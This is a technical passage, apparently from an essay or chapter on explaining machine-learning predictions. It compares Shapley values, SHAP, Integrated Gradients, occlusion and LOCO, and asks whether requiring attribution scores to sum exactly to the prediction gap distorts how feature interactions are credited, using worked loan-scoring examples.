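With all six remaining subsets of the loan features, the solution is 40, 30 and 30. With only the runs for a alone and b alone, the regression sets income to 20 and history to 0, matching the model. It has no data on collateral, so collateral gets the 80 points needed to reach the required total of 100. Adding the run for c alone gives the fifth row of the table. Without the constraint, the scores from those three runs would be 20, 0 and 0, and the missing 80 points would be a useful warning that the model depends on combinations of features. In practice, programs use many more runs, but still only a tiny fraction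 of the 2ᵈ subsets.

DeepLIFT works backwards through a network, using rules that make its scores sum to the change in output from a baseline, but the scores can depend on how the network is written. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that always return the same output. For inputs of zero or more, both compute the first input minus the second minus 1, or 0 if the result is negative, but one subtracts the 1 from the first input at an earlier stage. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's standard rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. Both pairs sum to 1, so an auditor who checks only the sum would accept either.

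Pfau and colleagues mention an even more serious problem. Earlier research had found that some methods with an exact total don't explain the differences between a trained network and an untrained one.

### Checks that can fail

Checking the sum is more informative when the calculation doesn't force the scores to add up. Integrated Gradients has an exact total in theory, but a computer has to replace the continuous path from the baseline to the input with a limited number of steps, m:

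$$\phi_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Bigr).$$

If a model multiplies two inputs, its output rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the exact scores are 0.5 each. With 20 steps, the formula gives 0.525 each, for a total of 1.05 instead of 1. With 300 steps, it gives about 0.502 each, for a total of about 1.003.

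Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the gap. They recommend comparing the two and adding steps if they are too far apart. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network. In the loan example, a 5% error in the total would be 5 points, enough to change the order of two features with similar scores.

Errors in the individual scores can also cancel. Take a model that returns the square of its first input minus the square of its second. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1) the output doesn't change, and the exact scores are 1 and −1. With a single step, the formula gives 2 and −2. Both scores are twice as large as they should be, but they still sum to 0, so the check passes. Doubling the number of steps reveals the error because the scores move to 1.5 and −1.5. An auditor should therefore check that the individual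 scores have stopped changing, as well as checking the total.

For tree models, the SHAP library can calculate exact Shapley values from the structure of the trees. It doesn't adjust the scores to fit the prediction, so it includes an additivity check. The check adds the scores to the base value and stops with an error if the total differs from the model's output by more than a small tolerance. Users can switch the check off.

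A failed check means that the scores don't explain the output the library compared them with. According to the error message, the first thing to check is whether the data have the same shape as the training data. The library may also have misread the model or compared the scores with a different kind of output, or the mismatch may come from rounding errors.

Rounding errors can be large enough to matter. Karczmarz and colleagues compared several programs for calculating Shapley values on trees and found that the results differed. They concluded that a version using single-precision numbers, which store about seven significant digits, would be "essentially useless". Even with double precision, the ten highest-ranked features were in a different order for one model with trees only four levels deep. On an artificial, unbalanced tree about 50 levels deep, rounding errors would dominate the result.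 If the check fails, it is better to measure the difference and find its source before switching the check off.

Passing the check doesn't rule out every mistake. If someone puts the data columns in the wrong order, the model and the explanation may both use the same wrong values. The scores then sum correctly to a prediction for an applicant who doesn't exist. An exact sum also doesn't make the scores stable. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if a few more training cases, with unknown outcomes, reach the leaves of a tree. If 30 of the 50 cases in a leaf belong to the class that the model predicts, the leaf's output is 0.6. Two more cases could move it anywhere between about 0.58 and 0.62. The SHAP scores change with the leaf outputs, for some individuals by a lot, but each new set of scores still sums exactly to its own gap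 between prediction and baseline.

### Which output the total refers to

Scores sum to the gap in one particular output, and they may not sum to anything useful after conversion to another scale. Zhu and colleagues note that a tree's leaves may contain probabilities or logits (log-odds). The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Many classification models add up evidence in log-odds and convert the total into a probability at the end.

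Suppose the baseline is 50% and two features each add 1 to the log-odds. Their scores sum exactly to the log-odds gap of 2. Log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 88.1%, so the gap in probability is 38.1 percentage points. Converting each score to a probability separately does not give increases that sum to this gap. Log-odds of 1 correspond to 73.1%, so each feature alone raises the probability by 23.1 points, and the two increases sum to 46.2 points, which is 8.1 more than the gap.

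The arithmetic in both calculations is correct. The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens as it approaches 100%, so whichever feature enters second adds only 15 points. This gives the features an interaction term of −8.1 in probability, although they don't interact in log-odds. The Shapley values for the probability are about 19 points each. Calculating them requires running the model on the probability scale, so an analyst who wants to report scores in percentage points has to explain the probability from the start.

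The baseline also depends on the scale. If it is the average over two cases with predicted probabilities of 10% and 50%, it is 30% when the probabilities are averaged, but averaging the log-odds gives a baseline equivalent to 25%. An auditor who converts a log-odds baseline into a probability and compares it with the average prediction will find a discrepancy even though both numbers are correct.

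Attributions can also differ depending on whether they explain the model's score or the decision based on it. Suppose the lender approves loans only for applicants who score at least 550, and writes approval as 1 and rejection as 0. In the loan example, only the applicant with all three features is approved, since every smaller subset scores 520 or less. The gap for the decision is 1, and income, history and collateral each get a third of it. The gap for the score is 100 points, of which income gets 40 and the others get 30 each. Both sets of attributions sum exactly to their gap, but income ranks first only for the score.

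## How an exact total forces interactions to be divided

In the loan example, 20 of the 100 points come from history and collateral together, and 60 come from all three features together. If the three individual scores must sum to 100, the method has to assign those 80 points to single features, although no feature produces them alone. The main objection to efficiency is that dividing these points hides how the features work together. Some critics add that it gives important features too little credit.

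### How group points become individual scores

The interaction terms of all the groups sum to the gap, and efficiency requires the individual scores to reach the same sum. Linearity then lets us treat each group as a small model of its own. Take a model that returns 60 points when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. The three scores must sum to 60, and the features are interchangeable in this model, so symmetry gives each of them 20. In a model that returns 20 points when history and collateral are both present, income never changes the output and gets 0, while history and collateral get 10 each. Income keeps the 20 points it adds alone. Adding these up gives 40, 30 and 30, the Shapley values from before. For any model, with m(T) for the interaction term of group T and |T| for its size,

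$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains that linearity and the null-feature rule alone guarantee neither an exact total nor equal treatment. Adding symmetry leaves the semivalues, in which the weight of a marginal contribution depends only on the size of the subset. Every semivalue gives each member of a group the same fraction of the group's interaction term. Efficiency fixes that fraction at one half for a pair, one third for a trio and so on, because the members' shares must add up to the whole term.

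### Different models, identical scores

Suppose another lender ignores income and looks only at history and collateral. The baseline applicant has neither, and the applicant has both. Here are four ways the lender's model could combine the two:

| Model | v, history alone | v, collateral alone | v, both | Interaction term of the pair | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50, 50 |
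| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50, 50 |
| Either suffices | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 50, 50 |
| Exclusive-or | 100 | 100 | 0 | −200 | 0, 0 |

When both features are needed, the interaction term is all 100 points, and each feature gets half. When either feature is enough, each adds 100 alone, but the pair also adds only 100, so the interaction term is −100. Splitting that equally gives each feature 100 − 50 = 50.

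Of the first three models, losing the collateral would lower the applicant's prediction by 50 points in the additive one, by 100 in the one that requires both features, and by nothing in the one where either feature suffices. The collateral's attribution is 50 in all three, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. Changing the formula won't help, because every exact method that treats interchangeable features alike must give each of the two features 50 of the 100 points.

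The exclusive-or case makes no sense for loans, but it is natural for fraud detection. Suppose a model adds 100 points of suspicion when the billing country and the delivery country differ. In the baseline order, both are the home country. In the order being explained, both are the same foreign country. The countries match in both orders, so the gap between the predictions is 0 and each field gets an attribution of 0. Changing either country alone would raise the suspicion score by 100 points, but a reader who sees the two zeros could easily conclude that the model ignores both fields.

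*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), a paper on Shapley values for causal models, notes that individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergies, where features are worth more together than separately, or redundancies, where they are worth less.

This loses information, but the loss matters less to someone who wants to know each feature's share of the total. If the applicant's 100 points earn a discount, and history and collateral are interchangeable, neither deserves more credit for the discount than the other in any of the first three models. The scores mislead only a reader who takes 50 as the effect of changing the feature.

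### Other ways to divide the same total

Efficiency requires only that the attributions add up exactly to the total. It does not require interactions to be split equally, although the equal split is often blamed on it. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families of exact rules, which include the Shapley value.

The Weber set contains every rule that averages marginal contributions over orders of entry with some fixed probabilities. If p(π) is the probability of order π and S(π, i) is the set of features that enter before i, then

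$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\,\bigl[v(S(\pi,i) \cup \{i\}) - v(S(\pi,i))\bigr].$$

The total is exact for any probabilities because the contributions within each order already sum to the gap. Equal probabilities give the Shapley value.

Giving the orders unequal probabilities can be reasonable. Frye and colleagues proposed using only orders in which causes enter before their effects. If the lender believes that applicants acquire collateral because they have an income, three of the six orders remain: a, b, c; a, c, b; and b, a, c. Averaging over these gives income 20, history about 27 and collateral about 53. Income's score falls by half, and the total is still 100.

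The Harsanyi set works on the interaction terms directly. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023), which applies it to streaming income, credits the idea to Vasil'ev's work of 1978 and 1981. Each term may go to the group's members in any proportions, as long as no proportion is negative and the members receive the whole term:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \lambda_i(T)\, m(T), \qquad \lambda_i(T) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i \in T} \lambda_i(T) = 1.$$

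The scores sum to the gap because the terms do. Equal proportions give the Shapley value again.

In the loan example, both families allow any three scores that sum to 100, as long as income gets between 20 and 80 and neither of the other scores is negative. The choice of rule can therefore move income from first, with 80, to last, with 20, even when the value function is fixed.

According to *On the set of imputations induced by the k-additive core* (2011), every single-order rule is also a way of sharing interaction terms, because it gives each group's whole term to the member that enters last. The reverse fails when some terms are negative. Suppose a model returns 100 if at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair has a term of 100, and the trio has a term of 100 − 300 = −200. A rule in the Harsanyi set may give two of the pair terms to the first feature, the remaining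 pair term to the second, and the −200 to the third. The scores of 200, 100 and −200 sum to 100, but the third feature's score is negative even though adding that feature never lowers the output.

Some established attribution methods also split joint terms unequally. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, show that Integrated Gradients divides each term of a model's polynomial expansion in proportion to the powers of the inputs. For the model x₁²x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives the first input 2/3 and the second 1/3, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

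**Equal-surplus rules.** Some exact rules do not divide the interaction terms one by one. The equal surplus rule gives each feature what it adds alone and spreads the remainder evenly. For the loan, the features add 20, 0 and 0 alone, which leaves 80 points, or 26⅔ for each. The scores are 46⅔, 26⅔ and 26⅔, which KernelSHAP also gives when it uses only the single-feature runs. Equal surplus breaks the null-feature rule, because an extra field on the application form that the model never used would get a quarter of the 80 points.

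*ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by averaging two numbers for each feature, the amount it adds to the prediction alone and the amount the prediction falls when it is removed. It then divides the difference between the exact total and the sum of these averages evenly among the features for which at least one of the two numbers isn't zero. For the loan, the averages are 50, 40 and 40, which is 30 too many, so the method subtracts 10 from each to get 40, 30 and 30. It needs only 2n + 2 subsets for n features. For 20 features that is 42 subsets, compared with more than a million for exact Shapley values. The result equals the Shapley value whenever no interaction term involves more than two features. On neural-network and XGBoost models of Californian house prices, it closely matched exact SHAP scores.

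But ESENSC can lower one feature's score because of interactions among the others. Suppose the lender adds a fourth feature, years at the same address, worth 40 points whatever else is in the application. The gap is now 140, and both methods' scores sum to it. The Shapley values are 40 each for income and address and 30 each for the other two features. The ESENSC scores are 42.5 for income and 32.5 for each of the others. The address feature loses 7.5 points because ESENSC spreads an excess created by the other three over all four.

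Hiraki and colleagues also examine proportional rules, which divide the gap in proportion to what each feature adds alone. In their example, one feature alone changes the output by −3, another alone changes it by +2, and both together change it by +1. The proportional scores are 3 and −2, while the Shapley values are −2 and 3. Both pairs sum to 1, but the proportional rule gives a positive score to the feature that lowers the output and a negative score to the one that raises it.

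### What people ask of an explanation

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that dividing a total additively gives most people who want an explanation the wrong kind of answer. In one of their examples, a model multiplies independent inputs whose averages are all zero. The expected output is zero unless every input is known, so the whole prediction is a single joint effect, which Shapley values divide equally among the inputs. If two inputs are 50 and 2, the prediction is 100 and each input gets 50, although one is 25 times as large as the other.

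Kumar and colleagues discuss this example in connection with the linearity axiom, but they also describe a rule without linearity that divides the total equally among all the features that matter, and it also gives 50 and 50. The scores are equal because replacing either input with its average makes the output zero, so the value function is the same for both. Any rule that respects symmetry would give the two inputs equal scores, even if the scores did not have to sum to the exact total.

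Their argument about people draws on research in philosophy and the social sciences. A survey by Miller found that people explain why one thing happened rather than another, and that they select among the possible causes. The philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a beetle species whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if the beetle carries either of two mutations. Asked why one beetle has long wings when another doesn't, people should prefer the temperature to either mutation as an explanation, because the temperature is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues say that dividing the outcome additively among the three causes conflicts with this preference.

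The conflict is partial. Let long wings have the value 1, and let the baseline be a beetle that has neither mutation and lives at an ordinary temperature. If the beetle being explained has both mutations, the Shapley value is 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the temperature ranks well ahead. If it has only one mutation, the temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each. Lipton would still prefer the temperature, since the other mutation could also have produced long wings, but this comparison leaves out the other mutation because both beetles lack it.

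SHAP scores answer one contrastive question, why the model returned this output rather than its average. Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no case with the average output, so nobody had reason to expect it. Each marginal contribution also answers a contrastive question, such as what collateral adds for an applicant who already has an income. Kumar and colleagues doubt that an average of all these answers is a sensible summary when people care about some contrasts far more than others. An applicant with an income and a clean history wants to know about the 80 points that collateral adds to those two, not the 0 points it adds to an empty application.

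They also point out that a positive attribution doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. Suppose a model computes 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2, and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2. Yet raising x further would lower the output. Since the model has only one feature, there is nothing to divide, and the problem doesn't come from interactions or the exact total.

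Suppose a data set contains an exact copy of one of its two features, and the analyst uses the conditional value function, which treats knowing the copy as equivalent to knowing the original. If the model needs both original features and the gap is 100, each gets 50 when only those two are listed. Listing the copy as a third feature changes the scores to about 67 for the feature without a copy and 17 each for the original and the copy. If either original feature suffices, listing the copy gives all three about 33. The copy therefore raises the score of the uncopied feature in the first case and lowers it in the second, although the predictions haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different numbers, depending on whether a sensitive feature and its stand-in are both listed.

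### Whether the total undervalues redundant features

A more specific charge is that efficiency pushes down the scores of features that overlap. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, illustrate it with eight yes/no features and the model

$$f = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3, 4x_4) + \max(6x_5, 6x_6, 6x_7, 7x_8).$$

With all eight features present and a baseline of zeros, the output is 4 + 7 = 11. Chang and colleagues expect feature 8, which can produce 7 alone, to get a larger attribution than feature 4, which can produce 4. But the Shapley value of feature 8 is 2.5 and that of feature 4 is 3.25.

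This happens because the features overlap. Feature 8 adds 7 if it enters before features 5, 6 and 7, but only 1 if any of them is already present, since that feature already supplies 6 of the points. In a random order, at least one of the three comes before feature 8 with probability 3/4, so feature 8 gets 7 − 6 × 3/4 = 2.5. Feature 4 loses only 1 point when a feature it overlaps with is already present, so it gets 4 − 3/4 = 3.25.

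Chang and colleagues rewrite the Shapley value to bring such losses into view. They define the interaction of features i and j, given a subset T of the others, as the amount by which the marginal contribution of i changes when j joins:

$$I_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

The Shapley value is then what i adds alone plus a weighted sum of these interactions:

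$$\phi_i = v(\{i\}) + \sum_{j \neq i}\ \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\; I_{ij}(T).$$

Chang and colleagues prove that a game has no negative interactions exactly when it is convex, meaning that a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. Neural networks routinely violate this condition, for instance when they take a maximum over neighbouring pixels or when an output saturates. The researchers argue that a fixed total in these cases "inevitably leads to lower attributions for some players".

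Their replacement, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), sets every negative I in the formula to zero. Feature 8 gets 7 and feature 4 gets 4. The loan model is convex, so API gives the usual 40, 30 and 30. For the two-feature models, API gives 50 and 50 if both features are needed and 100 and 100 if either suffices, whereas the Shapley values are the same in both cases. API also gives 100 and 100 for the exclusive-or, where the gap is 0.

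**Testing the diagnosis.** If the exact total were to blame for the order of features 4 and 8, rules without one should reverse it. Two such rules are the Banzhaf value, which averages over all subsets equally, and occlusion, which removes one feature from the full set. All the rules below differ only in how often a rival feature is already present when they measure a contribution:

| Rule | How often a rival is present | Feature 4 | Feature 8 | Total of all eight scores |
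|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | never | 4 | 7 | 32 |
| Shapley value | 3/4 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 11 |
| Banzhaf value | 7/8 | 3.125 | 1.75 | 7.5 |
| Occlusion | always | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Banzhaf and occlusion put feature 8 even further behind feature 4. If at least one rival is present a fraction p of the time, feature 8 gets 7 − 6p and feature 4 gets 4 − p, so feature 8 leads only when p is below 0.6. API also returns the first row for this model, because none of the model's interactions is positive. API gets the order that Chang and colleagues want by ignoring the overlap, and as a side effect its attributions don't sum to the prediction.

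An exact total is compatible with their preferred numbers. If the strongest feature in each group enters first, feature 8 gets 7, feature 4 gets 4, the others get 0, and the scores sum to 11. Interchangeable features still get equal scores. However, choosing the order to suit each model breaks linearity, and the rule doesn't specify an order when two features tie for strongest. If two features can each supply the same 7 points, efficiency and symmetry together require a score of 3.5 for each. Chang and colleagues are right that, with a fixed total, each additional copy of a useful feature lowers the scores of the other copies.

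It is also debatable whether ranking feature 4 (3.25) above feature 8 (2.5) is wrong. Removing feature 8 from the full input lowers the prediction by 1 point, and removing feature 4 lowers it by 3. Someone who wants to know which feature's removal lowers the prediction most should put feature 4 first.

Chang and colleagues tested API on two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet50, and on BERT, a language model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They divided each image into 400 patches and used gradients to approximate the interactions, since computing them directly would take far more model runs. On VGG19, the API scores concentrated on parts such as the eyes, nose and front paws of a red panda, while the approximate Shapley values were more spread out.

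Chang and colleagues added patches in order of their scores until the classifier's output probabilities almost matched those for the whole image. API needed 203 patches on average, KernelSHAP 272, approximate Shapley values 282 and Integrated Gradients 343. KernelSHAP sometimes did better than API when they instead measured the output after inserting the top 30% of patches or deleting the bottom 30%. They suggest that their gradient approximation may be responsible.

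The patch count is evidence that API can find a compact set of patches, but the max example doesn't explain why. In that example, adding features in order of their Shapley values recovers the full output of 11 after two features, 4 and then 8. The API order takes five, because it puts 5, 6 and 7, which add nothing, between 8 and 4. Restoring credit to redundant features is probably not the only thing that helped API on images.

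In the text experiment, the approximate Shapley value highlighted only "hardly be" in a negative review, while API highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". The longer highlight looks more sensible, but that is a reader's judgement of a few sentences. With 30 random orders, API took about three minutes on one image, longer than Integrated Gradients.

Dropping negative interactions also has drawbacks. One is that API isn't linear. Adding the "both needed" model to the "either suffices" model gives a model where each feature always adds 100, so API gives each feature 100. But each feature's API scores for the two separate models sum to 150. Chang and colleagues also warn that removing all negative interactions could misrepresent a variable's influence in regression problems, where a decrease in the output is meaningful. Loan scoring is such a problem.

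### Every single score weights the joint terms

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that even without an exact total, one must still decide how to credit interactions. Deng and colleagues prove that the scores of fourteen attribution methods are all weighted sums of the features' independent effects and interaction effects, with weights that differ between methods. In their example, a model recognises a study room by adding 3 points for a book and another 2 if a book, a desk and a lamp are all present. The Shapley value gives the book 3 plus a third of the 2 points, or about 3.67. Occlusion gives the book all 5 and the desk and the lamp 2 each, so it counts the same 2 points three times.

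*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) orders the choices by how much of each joint term a feature receives. The pure effect is what a feature does alone, so it includes none of the joint terms. The Shapley value, a partial effect, splits each term equally among its members. The full effect, which is the occlusion score, gives every member the whole term. For the loan, the pure effects are 20, 0 and 0, which leave out 80 points, and the full effects are 80, 80 and 80, which sum to 240. A Banzhaf value gives each member half of a pair's term and a quarter of a trio's, so a trio's members together receive three quarters of their term.

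The weight given to interactions can decide the sign of a score. Fumagalli and colleagues explain a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model rated it about 0.81 against a baseline of 0.54. The pure effect of "but" is negative, while its Shapley value and full effect are positive, because "but" raises the rating when it appears with "bad" or "enjoyable". All three scores are correct, but they give different weights to these interactions.

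Deng and colleagues also specify which weights are right. An independent effect should go entirely to its own feature, an interaction effect should go only to the features involved, and those features should together receive all of it. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and one version of DeepLIFT meet these conditions, and occlusion does not. But the last condition is efficiency applied to each term separately, so it can't independently support efficiency. It is a good rule for dividing a total into shares, but for measuring what would happen without the book, counting both points is correct because both would disappear.

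The reply therefore refutes the claim that rules without an exact total avoid arbitrary weights, but it does less to justify the equal split. Adding a feature to the baseline input gives its interactions a weight of 0, and removing it from the actual input gives them a weight of 1. Anyone can run these experiments, but no single change in the input gives a weight of one third.

### Faults that come from the value function

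Some misleading SHAP scores have a cause other than the requirement of an exact total, so removing that requirement would not change them. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives the example of a model with two yes/no features. If the first is present, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is absent, the output is 2 with the second feature and 0 without it. For an input with both features and a baseline with neither, the Shapley values are 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Yet the first feature alone guarantees the prediction, and the second has no effect when the first is present.

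Létoffé and colleagues blame only the value function for such cases and keep the Shapley value. They replace the model's output with a v(S) that is 1 if fixing the features in S at their current values guarantees the same prediction, and 0 otherwise. Here v is 1 for the first feature alone and for both, and 0 for the second alone, so the scores are 1 and 0. The scores still sum exactly to the total, but the total now represents whether the prediction is certain instead of a difference in output. They prove that under this value function a feature gets zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.

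Computing scores with that guarantee is NP-hard for some families of classifiers, meaning that no fast general algorithm is known. They therefore also tried a faster version, which runs the ordinary SHAP software on a model that outputs only whether the prediction stays the same. They compared it with ordinary SHAP on six small decision trees, with 112 possible inputs between them, and counted the cases in which an irrelevant feature got a larger score than a relevant one. Ordinary SHAP had 43 such cases and the faster version had none. The trees came from earlier work on the failings of SHAP scores, so the count is weak evidence of how common the problem is. They acknowledge that the faster version has no general guarantee.

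The original two-feature example supports their point about efficiency but not their word "solely". The Banzhaf value need not have an exact total, yet it gives the same 0 and 1 with the original value function. Occlusion, with that same value function, gives −1 and 0, because removing the first feature raises the output from 1 to 2 and removing the second changes nothing. It correctly gives the second feature no effect on this input because it measures only what happens when the other feature is present.

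## Removing one feature at a time (occlusion)

To calculate an occlusion score, an analyst removes one feature, runs the model again with everything else unchanged, and records how far the output drops. If the output rises instead, the score is negative. With N for the set of all features, the score of feature i is

$$o_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Scoring 20 features takes only 21 runs, one with the full input and one without each feature.

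The analyst has to decide what removing a feature means. In the loan example, it means replacing the applicant's "yes" with the baseline's "no", which gives collateral a score of 80. If the analyst instead averages over past applicants, half of whom had collateral, the output with the feature removed is 560, halfway between 520 and 600, and collateral gets only 40. The first score compares the applicant with someone who has no collateral, and the second with someone whose collateral status is unknown. An occlusion score means little unless the analyst also reports what replaced the feature.

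*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) describes two methods from 2008 that average in this way and work for any classifier, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and one by Lemaire and colleagues. Zeiler and Fergus applied the idea to photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). To test whether a neural network was recognising objects or relying on their surroundings, they moved a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". The resulting map shows where the network is sensitive, and its values don't need to add up to any particular total.

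*Explaining by Removing* groups occlusion with other methods that remove one feature at a time. These include permutation tests, which shuffle one column of the data and measure the drop in accuracy, and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which trains a new model without the feature.

### Why the loan scores sum to 240

The three loan scores of 80 sum to 240, although the gap is only 100, because each interaction term counts once for every member of its group:

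| Interaction term | Points | Features whose removal destroys it | Points in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| History and collateral | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| All three features | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Total | 100 | | 240 |

For any model, with m(T) for the interaction term of group T and |T| for its size, the sum exceeds the gap by

$$\sum_i o_i - v(N) = \sum_{T} (|T|-1)\,m(T).$$

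Single-feature terms drop out because |T| − 1 is zero. In the loan example, the excess is 20 + 2 × 60 = 140.

Each score of 80 is correct for this applicant, because removing that feature and keeping the other two would lower the prediction from 600 to 520. Adding the three scores is a mistake because each measures a drop from 600. Once the applicant loses the collateral and drops to 520, also losing the clean history changes nothing, and then losing the income lowers the prediction to 500. These successive drops of 80, 0 and 20 sum to 100. A loan officer can correctly tell the applicant that history and collateral are worth 80 points each, but would be wrong to conclude that losing both lowers the prediction by 160 points, since the actual drop is 80.

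Dividing the sum of 240 by the gap gives 2.4. This is the number of features that the average point of the gap depends on, but only if no interaction term is negative. Similarly, the sum of Penrose's voting-power scores is the average number of decisive members.

### When either feature is enough

The opposite happens with the lender that gives the full 100 points for either a clean history or collateral. Removing either one leaves the score at 100 because the other is still there, so both features get 0 and the attributions account for none of the 100-point gap.

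Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this failure with the expression "1 OR 1". The result is 1, and hiding either value leaves it at 1, so the removal methods assign no importance to either. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this approach "myopic" and conclude that a sound method has to look at all subsets of the features, which led them to the Shapley value and its exact total.

Their example shows a real danger, but each zero is correct taken separately, because hiding either value makes no difference while the other is visible. The mistake is to conclude that neither value is relevant because neither is necessary. If both are hidden, the chance that the answer is 1 drops to 3/4, so the pair does matter. An applicant with both a history and collateral would also be right to conclude that they could safely lose either one if they kept the other.

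### Comparing the sum with the gap

The reverse procedure adds one feature at a time to the baseline, which gives the pure effects of 20, 0 and 0 in the loan example. These scores suit someone who has none of the features and wants to know which single one would help. Occlusion is more useful to someone who already has them all, because it shows how much the prediction would fall if they lost one.

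The two procedures give different results in the following cases:

| Model | Gap | Scores from removing one feature | Sum | Scores from adding one feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan example | 100 | 80, 80, 80 | 240 | 20, 0, 0 | 20 |
| Two features, both needed | 100 | 100, 100 | 200 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two features, either suffices | 100 | 0, 0 | 0 | 100, 100 | 200 |
| Three features, any two suffice | 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
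| Four features, one pair of each kind | 200 | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 200 | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 200 |

An occlusion sum above the gap suggests synergy, and a sum below it suggests redundancy. If the features enter one at a time, in any order, their contributions sum to the gap. So if the occlusion scores sum to more than the gap, at least one feature must add more when it enters last than it added in its place in that order. If they sum to less, at least one feature must add less when it enters last.

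The sum of the occlusion scores shows only whether redundancy or synergy is larger, not whether the other is absent. For example, if any two of three features are enough to produce the prediction, removing one of the three changes nothing, so the scores sum to 0. This correctly indicates redundancy, but there is also synergy, because no feature has any effect alone.

In the last row, the model gives 100 points for having both of two features and another 100 for having either of two others. The occlusion scores sum exactly to the gap, and so do the scores from adding one feature at a time. An analyst could easily conclude that the four features act independently, even though every point depends on an interaction. Removing the features in pairs would reveal this, because removing both features in the second pair lowers the prediction by 100 points, although each has an occlusion score of 0.

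### The case for leaving out one covariate

Statisticians use the same idea to measure how much a feature matters over a whole population, where the quantity of interest is prediction error. LOCO fits one model with all the features and another without feature j. Its score is the increase in the average squared error:

$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\mu(X))^2\bigr],$$

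where Y is the outcome, μ the best prediction from all the features and μ₋ⱼ the best prediction without feature j. Because the second model is fitted from scratch, the other features can take over whatever they know about the missing one. Occlusion keeps the original model and gives them no such chance.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue for LOCO over the Shapley value. They see no reason to expect importance to be additive, especially when features interact. They also doubt that all the smaller models should count. If the value function measures prediction error, the Shapley value averages LOCO scores over models with fewer features, and most of those models predict badly. They ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the score of another is ten times as important. A LOCO score is easier to interpret because it measures the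 accuracy lost without the feature. It also takes much less computation, since accurate Shapley values can require refitting thousands of models when the data set is large.

Correlated features are a problem for both measures. Suppose ten features are exact copies of one another with a variance of 1, and the outcome is three times the first feature plus noise. Together, the features explain a variance of 9. Dropping any one of them doesn't make the predictions worse, so all ten LOCO scores are 0, and the Shapley values are 0.9 each. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider both results misleading about the first feature.

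If the outcome instead ignores the first feature and adds up the other nine, the explained variance is 81. LOCO again gives 0 to every feature, which is right for the first. The Shapley value gives 8.1 to each, including the first. Verdinelli and Wasserman's own expression for this score comes to about 81 because it doesn't divide the explained variance among the copies. They use the example to reject a claim in earlier papers that Shapley values solve the problem of correlation.

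They correct for this by dividing the LOCO score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model this gives the square of the feature's coefficient, however strongly the features are correlated, as long as none is a perfect copy of another. They also tried a version that treats the features as independent, but it needs predictions for combinations of feature values that hardly occur in the data, and in one simulation its estimates were far too low. They recommend the normalised score for general use and Shapley values only for special cases, such as computer experiments in which the user controls how the inputs vary.

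The argument is a strong case against treating Shapley values as the default measure of importance, but a weaker defence of the score they finally choose. LOCO's main advantage is that it measures the accuracy lost by dropping a feature, and the score no longer does so after the division. The division also assumes that the squared coefficient is the right answer in a linear model, which they admit is debatable. They also suggest a simpler method that keeps the original meaning, which is to drop the feature together with the features most correlated with it and measure how the loss grows as the group gets larger.

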